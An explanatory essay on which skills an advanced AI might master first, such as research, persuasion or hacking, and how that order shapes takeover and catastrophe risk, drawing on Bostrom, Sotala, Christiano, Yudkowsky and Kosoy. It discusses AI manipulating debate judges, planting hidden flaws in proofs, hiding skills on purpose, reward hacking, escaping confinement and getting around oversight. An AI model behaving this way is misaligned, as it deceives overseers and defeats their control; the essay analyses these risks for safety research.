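# Which capabilities a superintelligence would master first, and how the order shapes AI catastrophe

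## What it means for a capability to come first

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. An AI on its way to that level might not gain all its skills at the same rate. One system might design materials, drugs and machines better than any laboratory, but read people poorly and be unable to tell when they have stopped trusting it. Another might be able to talk most people into most things, but contribute nothing new to chemistry or engineering. The first could produce a weapon against which nobody has a defence, while the second would have to work through people who already control weapons, money or votes. Writers on AI risk disagree about which of these systems to expect, and events up to 2026 have added another candidate, a system that excels first at hacking and AI research.

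### Why an AI's skills may be uneven

The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), requires superiority to humans in "virtually all" domains, so a superintelligence could still lack some human abilities. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates the definition with an imaginary system that beats humans at 17 of 20 skills. The same paper calls a system that far exceeds people in only one or a few domains a "savant", and this category includes both pocket calculators and software that predicts how proteins fold. Bostrom calls such systems domain-specific superintelligences. *AI as IA* (2025) gives the examples of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, a Google program that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level.

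Those are narrow programs, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk, expects a general AI's abilities to be uneven too. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* argues that an AI improving itself would favour skills that serve many different goals. It would favour electrical engineering, which helps with almost anything it might want to build, over impressionist painting. In humans, many mental abilities correlate with a single measurable number, called *g*, but MIRI sees no obvious reason to expect an equally informative number for AI. Bostrom similarly argues that nobody would know what an AI with an IQ of 6,455 could do, since it might have little more than special-purpose algorithms for answering test questions.

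Bostrom guesses that a "seed AI", his term for an early system that can improve itself, would have to be good at mathematics, programming and computer science, so it might at first resemble the stereotype of a clever person with poor social skills. He warns against assuming that the mature system would keep this weakness.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

No single score would show what an advanced AI could do, so Bostrom instead lists six tasks that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. He says that an AI that excels sufficiently at one of these tasks has the corresponding superpower.

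| Superpower | The skill | What an AI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI and finding ways to improve thinking | Make itself more capable |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting and setting priorities | Reach distant goals against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people and influencing them | Recruit helpers, talk its way out of confinement, sway governments |
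| Hacking | Finding and using flaws in computer systems | Take over computers, money or infrastructure, or break out of confinement |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies, such as biotechnology | Build weapons, surveillance systems or spacecraft |
| Economic productivity | Doing intellectual work that people pay for | Earn money for influence, services and hardware |

In the opening contrast, the inventor is strong in technology research and the persuader in social manipulation, but neither yet has a superpower in Bostrom's sense. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that outperformed every individual chemist would not qualify unless it also outperformed all the world's laboratories combined, including any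 other AI systems they use. Bostrom concludes that at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time.

This standard suits some skills better than others. We can at least imagine adding up the world's research output, but it is much less clear what the combined persuasiveness of eight billion people would mean. For manipulation, hacking and strategizing, Bostrom also offers a more natural comparison with the people the AI is up against, namely its targets, computer security experts and strategic rivals.

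Bostrom also holds that an AI could use one skill to acquire others. An AI with the intelligence amplification superpower could build itself new mental modules, including ones for empathy or political judgement. An AI that excelled at strategy could improve less directly, by manoeuvring itself into a position where human researchers work to improve it. The easier such steps are, the less the order matters, because an AI that led in one skill would soon acquire the others.

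Bostrom is undecided about how long a lopsided AI could last. He suspects that building a machine with any one superpower would already require solving the general problem of AI. Yet he can conceive of a specialised engineering AI that simulates molecules and turns loosely worded requests into designs for tiny machines, but has no other skills. He also questions this example, because such an AI would need to understand what its users meant, foresee how a design would behave outside the simulation, cope with unexpected faults and obtain materials, and much of that lies outside engineering.

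Other writers doubt that progress in one skill would improve the rest. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes in a review of Bostrom's book, regards intelligence as a name for having many good mental modules, so that "there's no one place to improve it". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) argues that runaway growth would be limited by how hard it is to improve at the particular tasks an AI needs. MIRI replies with the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument for runaway growth, which doesn't rely on general intelligence. It holds that systems that program better than we do could create systems that program better still, and that if other reasoning abilities correlate with programming ability, they will improve too.

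Chalmers's argument depends heavily on its "if", which MIRI treats as an open question. Suppose an AI finds a cascade of improvements to its programming. Its grasp of physics and psychology might improve too, or might lag far behind. If both kept pace, the same machine would soon be both the inventor and the persuader, but if only physics did, the world could have just the inventor for years.

### Crucial capabilities

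So far this report has treated superintelligence as the source of the danger and the superpowers as its parts. The AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala questions that starting point in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. The standard argument is that an AI could become superintelligent and that superintelligence would let it take over the world. Sotala argues that an AI with only the abilities needed for a takeover would be just as great a threat, even though it would be mediocre or worse at many things and so would not count as superintelligent. He calls these abilities crucial capabilities. His list focuses on skills that could do major damage, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and he expects that others exist.

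The order matters because a single skill may be enough to make an AI dangerous. If so, the first skill to become good enough determines what kind of catastrophe is possible, even while the AI is still unimpressive in other respects. The order would matter little if an AI needed the complete set of skills to be dangerous. Sotala adds that the possibility of one skill being enough answers people who dismiss superintelligence on the ground that intelligence has many dimensions, since an AI does not have to lead on all of them to be a threat.

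*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a similar point about "prepotent" AI, meaning AI whose deployment would transform humanity's situation in a way that no group of humans could stop or reverse, even if every human agreed to try. Any one of several abilities might be enough, including research and engineering beyond the collective efforts of the world's top human professionals, copying itself and consuming resources too fast for anyone to intervene, or social acumen. The paper compares such an AI to a virus, which needs only the domain-specific ability to get past its host's immune system.

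A skill's danger threshold is the level at which it could cause a catastrophe given the defences of the time, so the threshold can change even if the AI does not. Sotala observes, for example, that the level of biological attack capability that would pose a major risk depends on how good the world's biological defences are. The threshold can also be surprisingly low, since a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), citing Sotala, notes that a manipulative AI might need to influence only a few people, provided they held positions of power, so the persuader in the opening contrast might not have to win over a whole population.

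The threshold also depends on the severity of the outcome in question. Bostrom uses a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough to allow complete world domination. Sotala adds a lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. He defines a catastrophe as ten million or more deaths. The lower threshold covers cases that Bostrom's leaves out, such as an AI that kills much of humanity but is destroyed in the attack.

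Sotala gives a reason why an AI capable of reaching a decisive advantage might act before it had one. If several AI systems are each preparing to act, every delay raises the chance that another moves first, so an AI may do best to act early, even with a slim chance of success, if waiting would reduce that chance further. It may also want something short of domination, such as enough independence to protect itself from more powerful AIs. Both possibilities make an AI with only one strong skill a more realistic danger than it would seem from Bostrom's measure alone. Sotala then combines these factors into whole scenarios, which bear on the form a catastrophe would take.

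### Three meanings of "first"

The claim that a capability will "come first" is ambiguous. It can mean that the capability is the first in which an AI surpasses the best human, the first in which an AI surpasses the combined ability of civilisation, or the first to cross its danger threshold.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) counts an AI as having "advanced capability" when it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, political strategy and persuasion. Bostrom defines superpowers relative to civilisation, and Sotala defines crucial capabilities relative to the danger threshold. An AI slightly better than the best living military strategist would have an advanced capability by Carlsmith's definition but not a superpower by Bostrom's. Whether Sotala would call it dangerous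 would depend on what it could do with the skill.

A skill can pass one of these marks without ever reaching another. Computers overtook the best human at chess decades ago, but no one thinks that being better at chess would make an AI dangerous. A skill can also become dangerous before it reaches the level of the best human. An AI hacker of average professional ability might do great harm if someone ran a hundred thousand copies at once.

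Forecasters can appear to disagree when they only mean different things by "first". Suppose that an AI becomes a better persuader than any human, and two years later a better biologist than any human. Measured against the best human, persuasion came first. But if by then the public has grown wary of machine-made arguments and governments have done little to prepare for new diseases, biology could cross its danger threshold before persuasion does. Forecasters who had predicted "persuasion first" and "biology first" could then both claim to have been right. Writers on this subject sometimes talk past each other in this way, and keeping the meanings separate makes it easier to judge the exchange between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano over research and manipulation.

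For catastrophic risk, the danger threshold is the meaning of "first" that matters, but it is also the hardest to measure. Researchers can compare an AI with a human expert by giving both the same task. But to place a danger threshold, they need a step-by-step account of how the skill would lead to mass harm and what might interrupt it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds such accounts notably lacking and describes most statements of extinction risk from AI as comparatively vague.

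### Davis's objection

Much of this reasoning assumes that an AI with superior abilities would gain power to match. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, disputes this in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom argues that humans owe their dominant position to a slight expansion of the mental faculties found in other animals, and infers that a much greater intelligence would be extremely powerful. Davis points out that a far larger growth in brain size and complexity came before humans and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to stand to a human as a human stands to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it were instead like an elephant to a mouse. Davis also argues that greater speed only saves time, since a slower machine could do everything a faster one does if its owners were willing to wait.

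*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* replies that Davis confuses intelligence with brain size. That is a fair reply to the elephant example, but the objection also holds for other animals. Carlsmith, who takes the risk from AI seriously, grants that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that a single human without education or tools might well do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which suggests that culture and technology account for a good part of human power.

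MIRI answers that Davis attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom makes, and that saving time is the very ability to worry about. AI scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. The factor of a million is an estimate of what physics permits, not a forecast for any particular machine. Bostrom bases it on comparisons such as the speed of light with the speed of nerve signals. MIRI also concedes an important exception. If a discovery depends on first building a huge particle accelerator, construction time may limit progress, however fast the AI thinks.

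Davis's objection is strongest against the step from general intelligence to general power. It is weaker against Sotala's argument, which concerns what a particular skill could achieve against particular defences. But even that argument has to establish, for each skill, how much more harm a further improvement would make possible. A better chemist may still have to wait for experiments to finish, and a better persuader still needs people to listen. Davis observes that a master manipulator would need a good understanding of what people consider moral, because an AI that seemed completely amoral would be at a great disadvantage in dealing with them. If extra skill makes more additional harm possible in some fields than in others, the ability that improves fastest may not be the first to become dangerous.

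## The dispute over whether research or manipulation comes first

In 2022 Yudkowsky and Christiano briefly debated in public whether an AI capable of decisive engineering would also be able to manipulate people. If research skill comes first, people may for a time be able to use an AI's discoveries, including those about AI safety, and still judge its arguments for themselves. If manipulation comes first, or the two arrive together, people could not rely on their own judgement of anything the AI told them.

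### The exchange

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone. One is that developers must get an AI's goals right the first time it operates at a dangerous level, because nobody would survive a failure to try again. He gives several examples of an AI at this level. It might build a nanosystem (a system of molecular machines) with its developers' permission, or without permission by getting onto the internet and paying a person to help. It might build a smarter AI on computers it had hacked. It might be able to treat people as "manipulable machinery" while having some two-way contact with them. Or it might improve itself until it could do one of these things.

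These examples are alternatives, and Yudkowsky doesn't rank them. An AI that pays someone for help needs little social skill, since it only has to pass for an ordinary customer. But other items on his list suggest that he expects the abilities to arrive together. He argues that methods for solving the problems we want solved will also solve problems we don't want solved, just as nobody could build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. He also thinks that an AI much smarter than people could probably escape their control even if all it could do was produce output for them to look at.

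In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) takes Yudkowsky to mean that the abilities to do research and to manipulate people arrive together. Yudkowsky believes that survival requires a "pivotal act", a feat large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. On Christiano's reading, Yudkowsky expects any AI capable of such an act to be very good at manipulation too. One proposal for checking the work of systems that know more than we do is to have AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. That would then be pointless, because the debaters could talk the judge into anything.

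Christiano gives four reasons to doubt that AI would master manipulation before research. An AI with a human-like balance of abilities might excel at either first. Developers would train and equip the AI for research. Many AIs would work together on research, while a manipulator would often work alone. And evolution prepared humans less for research than for persuasion, so human performance at research should be easier to beat.

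### Whether general skill brings both

Christiano expects that if an AI's abilities were in the same proportions as a person's and all rose together, it would become superhuman at research and persuasion at around the same time, though either could come slightly earlier. This removes the presumption that an AI able to do decisive engineering must already be a master manipulator, but it doesn't favour research coming first.

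The argument depends on AI having a human profile of abilities, which Christiano treats as uncertain. He finds it plausible that AIs will learn much of how to think by predicting humans, which would keep their relative strengths roughly human. But he also expects their speed and low cost to transform the world while they are still worse than people in many important ways. He originally added that such systems would make human contributions to alignment, the work of giving AIs the goals their developers intend, obsolete, but withdrew this claim after the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned it in the replies to *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Shah otherwise agreed with almost the whole post and did not list the manipulation argument among his exceptions. This is only mild support for the argument, since he gave no separate reasons for accepting it.

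Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the exchange in December 2023, gives a reason to expect AI's mix of abilities to become less like a human's. A model that learns purely by imitation has to reproduce people's spelling, style and mistakes as carefully as the content of what they write, because its training score counts all of these. An AI that learns to solve the task directly can ignore the irrelevant parts and should need far fewer resources. Developers therefore start with imitation and then add reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Kosoy worries that this loses whatever safety imitation provided. Adding reinforcement learning also weakens Christiano's argument, because the more an AI learns from results, the less reason there is to expect its balance of abilities to resemble a human's.

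The deeper disagreement is about how far skills transfer from one field to another. Yudkowsky points out that it would be impractical to train an AI through a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, so an AI that succeeded would have to apply its abilities far beyond the tasks it had practised. Shah, who is unsure of his reading, takes this to mean that an AI trained on easier tasks would either be too weak for the job or have learned a "general core of intelligence". If such a core exists, an AI that had it could presumably use it to manipulate people as well as to build nanotechnology.

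Christiano instead expects early systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback, then combine these abilities in large projects, at first alongside many human workers. Each component could be excellent at its own job without understanding much about the people who supervised it. Together, such components might design a remarkable machine but still be poor at persuading people to use it.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the same forums, makes a stronger claim about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a current training method in which a model gets credit when its answer passes an automatic check. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis argues that the method works only where checking is easy, that the resulting skills do not carry over to other domains, and that the training may damage more general abilities. If so, a developer could greatly improve a model's mathematics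 or programming while leaving its ability to manipulate roughly unchanged. But Ruthenis gives no measurements to support these claims. A direct test would compare the same model's persuasiveness before and after such training.

### What training rewards

Christiano thinks AI seems much more likely to become superhuman at research "if that's what we want", because developers would then train it mainly for research and give it tools made for the purpose. His prediction depends as much on what developers choose as on which skills are easier for AI to learn. A company that trained its models mainly to sell things might see them master manipulation first.

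Actual language models are first trained on human writing, much of it meant to persuade. Developers then adjust the models using people's ratings of their answers, so the models learn what people approve of. Christiano's own post gives a good argument that this matters, in a footnote on the difficulties of alignment. He warns that an AI trained to score well with human evaluators will eventually learn their errors. He adds that an AI that understands the world already has a model of how people think and judge, and can quickly use it to predict the evaluators. Even an AI without such a model might find it easier to learn what a human would say than to learn the intended behaviour.

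Training on approval counts against Christiano's second reason because it gives the AI a model of humans, but that model is only part of what a manipulator needs. Predicting which wrong answer a hurried evaluator will accept is much easier than persuading a suspicious official over several months to reverse a policy. The evaluator has no stake in the answer and no colleagues to consult, and the AI gets an immediate score. Few developers have a training signal for persuading such an official, where success is rare and takes a long time to show.

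Developers may also want persuasion for its own sake. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* quotes Dawn Bloxwich, a director at Google DeepMind, who cites persuading people to eat better or drop bad habits as good uses of influence. A successful health coach or tutor has to change what people do. If enough products need this skill, even companies whose main ambition is science may not train AI primarily for research.

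Kosoy suggests that it may be much easier to state formal objectives, and so to produce training data, for AI research than for alignment research. The advantage Christiano describes may therefore be limited to research that can be clearly scored. An AI could quickly get better at making models more capable while helping much less with the problem Christiano hopes to use it for.

### Many researchers and one debater

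Research divides well among many workers. One AI can look for ideas while others criticise them, write code or check results, and their findings accumulate. Christiano contrasts this with manipulation, which he says is "often" done by a single AI trying to win a debate. He is right about that setting, because the people running the debate decide how many AIs take part and what each may send to the judge.

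Kosoy discusses a related safeguard, in which people break a task into small steps and each overseer sees only a little information. This gives a manipulative AI fewer chances to influence any of them. She doubts that this would be enough, because the remaining chances might still suffice for an attack, or the AI might leave the overseers alone and exploit a flaw in the computer system it runs on. She also doubts that general reasoning can be divided this way, since understanding a complicated argument may require learning a new way of thinking, which no small piece of the argument could teach.

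Outside a debate, thousands of copies of an AI manipulator could try different approaches on different people and share whatever worked. The comparison between a team of AI researchers and a lone AI persuader is therefore relevant to the safety method Christiano has in mind, but it is only weak evidence about which ability would be more dangerous in the wider world.

### What evolution prepared people for

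Christiano calls research "wildly out of distribution for humans", meaning that it is unlike the tasks human minds evolved to do. Our ancestors had to read each other's intentions, win allies and spot cheats, but they never had to design a microchip. If evolution made people good at influencing others and resisting influence, AI has to beat a higher human standard in manipulation than in research. One commenter on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* concluded that people might have a comparative advantage in dealing with deception by AI.

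Christiano says he expects this only "very weakly", and the argument doesn't establish which capability comes first. Comparative advantage depends on how large an AI's lead is in each field relative to its lead in others. If an AI were a hundred times better than the best humans at research and twice as good at persuasion, its comparative advantage would be in research. But it might still have overtaken the best persuaders several years before it overtook the best scientists.

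Recent evidence also suggests that an AI can be more persuasive than people without matching their evolved social skills. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes four experiments with 18,978 typed conversations involving 6,923 people. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans, even though the experts chose their issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. The researchers attributed the AI's advantage to supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length.

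The tie fits Christiano's picture of human ability, since skilled people matched the AI once it lost its speed advantage. But the result without those limits counts against the order he tentatively favours, because the AI didn't need a deeper understanding of people to win. Typed argument also favours a machine, because people evolved to judge faces, voices and long acquaintances, none of which are present in a text conversation with a stranger.

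### Deception by means of research

A research AI might also deceive its judges through the research itself. Christiano holds that checking a result is much easier than producing it in virtually every field, so people could use an AI's work without matching its abilities. Some commenters disagreed, and one cited Alfred Kempe's nineteenth-century proof of the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians generally accepted the proof for eleven years before somebody found the flaw. Kempe's mistake was honest, and an AI that planted a flaw on purpose could choose one that was much harder to find.

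Such an AI would need no special insight into human weaknesses. It would manipulate its judges, in the sense of deceiving them, through its mathematics. Christiano could still be right about the order, but the order would be less reassuring than he suggests. Even if an AI were far better at research than at reading people, people might still be unable to trust its results.

Debate is meant to address this problem by having an equally capable opponent look for the flaw. Yudkowsky expects AIs to cooperate against such checks. Christiano answers that developers need not rely on what the AIs want, because training can select for systems that raise compelling objections to one another's proposals. Kosoy replies that an AI might compete honestly most of the time and behave differently at a critical moment, for example by convincing a human to release a dangerous AI. Further training could correct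 this behaviour, but the damage might already be irreversible.

### How long a lead would last

A lead in research is useful only if there is time to use it. Christiano thinks the transition from AI having a large impact to an unrecognisably transformed world will more likely take years than decades, with a real chance that it takes months. He expects AIs to get gradually better at improving themselves, whereas Kosoy thinks it fairly plausible that powerful self-improvement arrives early and immediately becomes the main source of further progress.

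Kosoy builds on a model that Christiano used, in which the rate of progress equals the square of the level already reached (dx/dt = x²). Progress is smooth but becomes infinite within a finite time. She proposes two such curves, one for AI that helps researchers in ordinary ways and one for AI designed specifically to improve itself. The second starts lower, and actual progress follows whichever curve is higher. When the second overtakes the first, the level of ability doesn't jump, but the rate of improvement might.

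A small extension shows how this would affect the time between the two abilities. If ability grows at the rate dx/dt = kx², and research becomes decisive at level *a* and manipulation at a higher level *b*, the time between them is (1/k)(1/a − 1/b). If the switch to self-improving AI made *k* ten times larger just before level *a*, a lead of two years would shrink to about ten weeks. This is only an illustration, since it measures both abilities with a single number and they could well improve at different rates. But it shows how people could have almost no time to benefit even if Christiano is right that research comes first.

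### Altman's forecast

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might have "some very strange outcomes". Lee (2023) reported for Fox News, in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, that Altman did not say what those outcomes might be.

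Altman's forecast is often relevant to the dispute, but it doesn't contradict Christiano, because it compares persuasion with general intelligence, not with research. Both men would be right if AI surpassed the best scientists first, the best persuaders next and people in general only later. The experiments that Clark describes give some support to Altman's forecast, at least for typed conversation. They also suggest a reason for his order that he did not give in 2023. An AI can respond quickly and draw on a wide range of facts long before it can match humans at everything, and those abilities may be enough for superhuman persuasion in conversation.

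Altman gave a different reason for concern two years later in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. He imagined the whole world talking to one model that keeps learning from those conversations and subtly convinces people of something, without anyone having intended it. Because of its reach, such a model could shift the opinions of a whole society even if it were no better than a good human persuader in any single conversation.

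Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people "pretty hard to persuade", a doubt that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share. His objection is that even the best possible persuader might not achieve much. The later experiments do not refute this, because they compare AI with human experts, and an AI can be better than the experts at changing minds even if the experts change very few.

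In the same interview, Altman said he saw in GPT-5 a first "glimmer" of AI doing new science, and thought there was a chance that GPT-6, then unreleased, would make a large leap. But he did not think GPT-6 would know the "intangibles" that OpenAI needed for its talks with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and he expected to keep consulting human experts. Models have advanced a good deal since October 2025, but it is still useful to distinguish winning over strangers on a policy question from knowing how to deal with a particular government. An AI trying to influence a few powerful people would need more of the second skill.

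### What would change each side's mind

Christiano complains that Yudkowsky's record is hard to assess because many of his predictions seem to apply only at some later stage of AI. Christiano offers to make his own predictions on any question that Yudkowsky thinks would be informative. Their disagreement about manipulation suggests an experiment in which two AIs debate questions whose answers the researchers know but the judge does not. One AI would defend a false answer, and the researchers would repeat the experiment as models get better at research.

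If judges' accuracy fell as fast as research ability rose, even with plenty of time and a capable opponent to point out errors, Christiano would have good reason to give up his expectation that research comes before manipulation. The evidence would be especially strong if nobody had trained the models to persuade, because his argument from training implies that such models should lag at manipulation. Researchers would also have to find out how the judges went wrong. If the AI had misled them with subtle technical flaws, the result would count against debate as a safety method, but not against the claim that research comes first.

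Yudkowsky's expectation would look less plausible if AI far surpassed the best human researchers over several generations of models while judges continued to see through false arguments. He might still not be reassured, since he wrote in a reply to Kosoy's review that people cannot solve these problems by adjusting systems weak enough to be safe and hoping that the behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. An AI might also conceal its skill. Kosoy notes that an AI trained in a field with plenty of data could deliberately fail in a field with little. Christiano replies that training rewards impressive results and so weeds out systems that hold back. This is reasonable for research, but developers do not normally reward models for manipulating people, so an AI might hide that skill without penalty. An AI's poor performance at manipulation is therefore weaker evidence of its true ability than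 good performance at research.

Altman's forecast would be wrong if AI surpassed people in overall ability while skilled human persuaders could still match it at persuasion. In typed conversation, skilled persuaders already cannot match AI unless it is slowed down. It is still unclear how well an AI could persuade people who are on their guard, have advisers and can take weeks to decide, as officials who control weapons usually can.

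## How training, feedback and danger thresholds set the order

Christiano expects research to come before manipulation partly because of what developers choose to train. Some skills are also much easier to train than others. How fast an AI improves at a skill depends on how easily someone can check an answer, how long feedback takes, how much training data exists, how much developers want the skill, and how far the best humans are from the limit of what is possible. The danger threshold determines how much the skill has to improve before it becomes dangerous.

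### Cheap and expensive checks

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, points out that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve but only a moment to check. Other tasks are harder to verify than to solve. Anyone can propose a scientific hypothesis, but testing it may take years. Wei's "law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* ("AI will do everything that is easy to verify"), lists Wei's five conditions for easy verification: an objective right answer, a check that takes seconds, the ability to check many answers at once, a score that closely follows real quality, and a graded score, so that answers can be ranked.

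The law reflects how reinforcement learning on checkable answers works. A developer gives the model a problem, and the model writes, for example, 64 attempts. A program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. This requires no example solutions, and the developer can repeat it with millions of problems. But if all 64 attempts fail, the model learns nothing about which came closest. Giving partial credit helps, as does choosing problems near the limit of what the model can already do.

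Mathematics suits this method very well because a program can compare a final answer with an answer key, or check each step of a proof written in a formal language. Software suits it nearly as well because a program can run tests on the code, but tests catch only the faults their author thought of. When METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, revised its tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*, it changed or removed some that had scoring errors or were easy to "reward-hack", meaning that a model could get the score without doing the work. Training a model on such tasks would teach it to cheat.

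Laboratory science has no such program, since somebody has to make a new compound and test it to find out whether it works. In persuasion, the only real check is a person's response.

Developers can move a task from one group to the other by preparing for it. Competition problems became easy to check once someone had written down the answers. A laboratory could hide its past results from a model and use them as an answer key, though only for questions the laboratory had already answered. For persuasion, a developer could replace the listener with software that predicts how people respond. The model would then learn to make arguments that the software predicts will persuade people, but those predictions might be wrong.

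### Fast and slow feedback

Attitude change is easy to score. A researcher asks people how strongly they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, lets them talk to an AI for ten minutes, and asks again. The difference between the two answers shows how much each person moved, and thousands of people can take part at once. It is less clear that the score meets Wei's condition of tracking real quality, because people may change their answer out of politeness or forget the argument within days.

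Lasting influence on behaviour is much harder to score. To find out whether a conversation changed how somebody votes or runs a department, a researcher has to follow participants for months, and some will drop out. Meanwhile, participants also talk to friends and read the news, so it is hard to tell what the AI contributed. Some of the most important behaviour is also private or happens only once.

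A developer who waits for the results of each round of conversations before starting the next can run more than 50,000 rounds a year if feedback takes ten minutes, but only two if it takes six months. Adding more participants would make each round more informative but no shorter. Mathematics and most software tests return a result within seconds or minutes, while laboratory experiments can take days or months.

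Training is therefore likely to make an AI good at changing what people say immediately after a conversation. This skill may carry over to lasting influence, which matters most for the danger threshold because an AI gains no power from an official who agrees with it one day and changes his mind after talking to colleagues the next.

### Training data and demand

Mathematics and software have plenty of training data. Programmers have published a great deal of code, and developers can generate new mathematical problems automatically. Laboratory science has a large literature, but journals favour experiments that worked, and much practical knowledge never gets written down. The internet has many examples of persuasion, such as arguments, advertisements and speeches, but usually no record of what the audience did afterwards.

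*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes the unevenness of AI to gaps of this kind. It argues that some brain functions, including social reasoning and emotional intelligence, shape what people do but are hard to infer from their behaviour alone, so a model trained on that behaviour doesn't pick them up. A transcript of a negotiation, for example, contains what the negotiator said, but not how she noticed that the other side was losing patience. If the paper is right, an AI could master written argument long before it could handle a difficult relationship. But the paper finds that current benchmarks hardly measure these functions, so it is hard to say how far behind AI is.

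Developers also have limited computing power and staff. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) models training as a fixed budget of adjustments divided among many skills. It proves, within this model, that persistently concentrating the budget on some skills produces uneven gains, and that favouring one skill can hold back others unless they share enough structure. Mathematics and programming plausibly share much structure, since both need long chains of exact steps. It is less clear that either shares much with judging an official's mood.

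Demand for software is very strong, partly because AI companies use it themselves. For *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Mathematics has fewer paying customers, but developers value it as a cheap way to train and test reasoning. Demand for laboratory science comes largely from medicine and industry, and demand for persuasion from products such as health coaches and tutors.

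### The room above human performance

Christiano's argument from evolution is about how soon an AI could overtake people. How much further it could then improve depends on the best performance any system could achieve.

Experts have failed for decades to solve some problems in mathematics, which suggests a lot of room above human ability. Software probably has a lot too, since widely used programs still contain serious flaws. In laboratory science, the laws of nature set the ceiling, which is probably far beyond current technology, although an AI might need many slow experiments to get there. Persuasion depends on the listener, so its ceiling may be low if Cowen is right that people are hard to persuade.

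Tests that compare AI with people give little information about this. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing an AI and a sample of people on ten mental faculties, then ranking the AI on each by the percentage of people it outperforms. This is a sensible way to find out when an AI passes humans, but an AI that beats everyone in the sample gets the same rank whether it is slightly better or a thousand times better. That difference may determine whether the AI has reached the danger threshold.

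### A simple threshold model

Suppose a skill starts at level *c*, improves by *r* points a year and becomes dangerous at level *h*. It reaches *h* after (*h* − *c*)/*r* years. Checking, feedback, data and demand mostly affect *r*, and the world's defences affect *h*. Replacing *h* with the level of the best humans gives the time when the AI overtakes them.

The figures in this example are invented:

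| Skill | Start | Growth per year | Passes the best humans | Becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 40 | 20 | At 80, after 2 years | At 120, after 4 years |
| Persuasion | 70 | 10 | At 80, after 1 year | At 130, after 6 years |
| Science, with better biological defences | 40 | 20 | At 80, after 2 years | At 180, after 7 years |

Persuasion becomes superhuman first, but science becomes dangerous first because it improves twice as fast and starts only slightly further from its danger threshold. Better biological defences could make persuasion dangerous first, without any change in the AI, if they raised the threshold for science above 160, the level science reaches after six years. A threshold of 150 would delay the danger from science by 18 months, but science would still become dangerous before persuasion.

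The points have no meaning outside the example, and a point of science is not equal to a point of persuasion. This doesn't affect the dates, because doubling *c*, *r* and *h* for one skill leaves its crossing time unchanged.

Defences may also improve continuously. If the threshold rises by *d* points a year, the crossing time becomes (*h* − *c*)/(*r* − *d*). Defences against science that start at 120 and improve by 10 points a year would delay the crossing from four years to eight, and defences that improved by 20 points a year would prevent it for as long as they kept pace. If people instead trusted AI more each year, so that the persuasion threshold dropped by 5 points annually, persuasion would become dangerous after four years instead of six. But if no persuader could score above 110, persuasion would never reach its threshold of 130.

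### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is Bostrom's point that an AI could use one skill to build up others. Suppose science passes the best humans after two years and its discoveries then double the growth of persuasion, for instance by giving the AI a better account of how people make decisions. Persuasion is at 90 by then, 40 points below its danger threshold. At 20 points a year, it reaches that threshold after four years in total, at the same time as science. If its growth tripled instead, persuasion would become dangerous about eight months before science.

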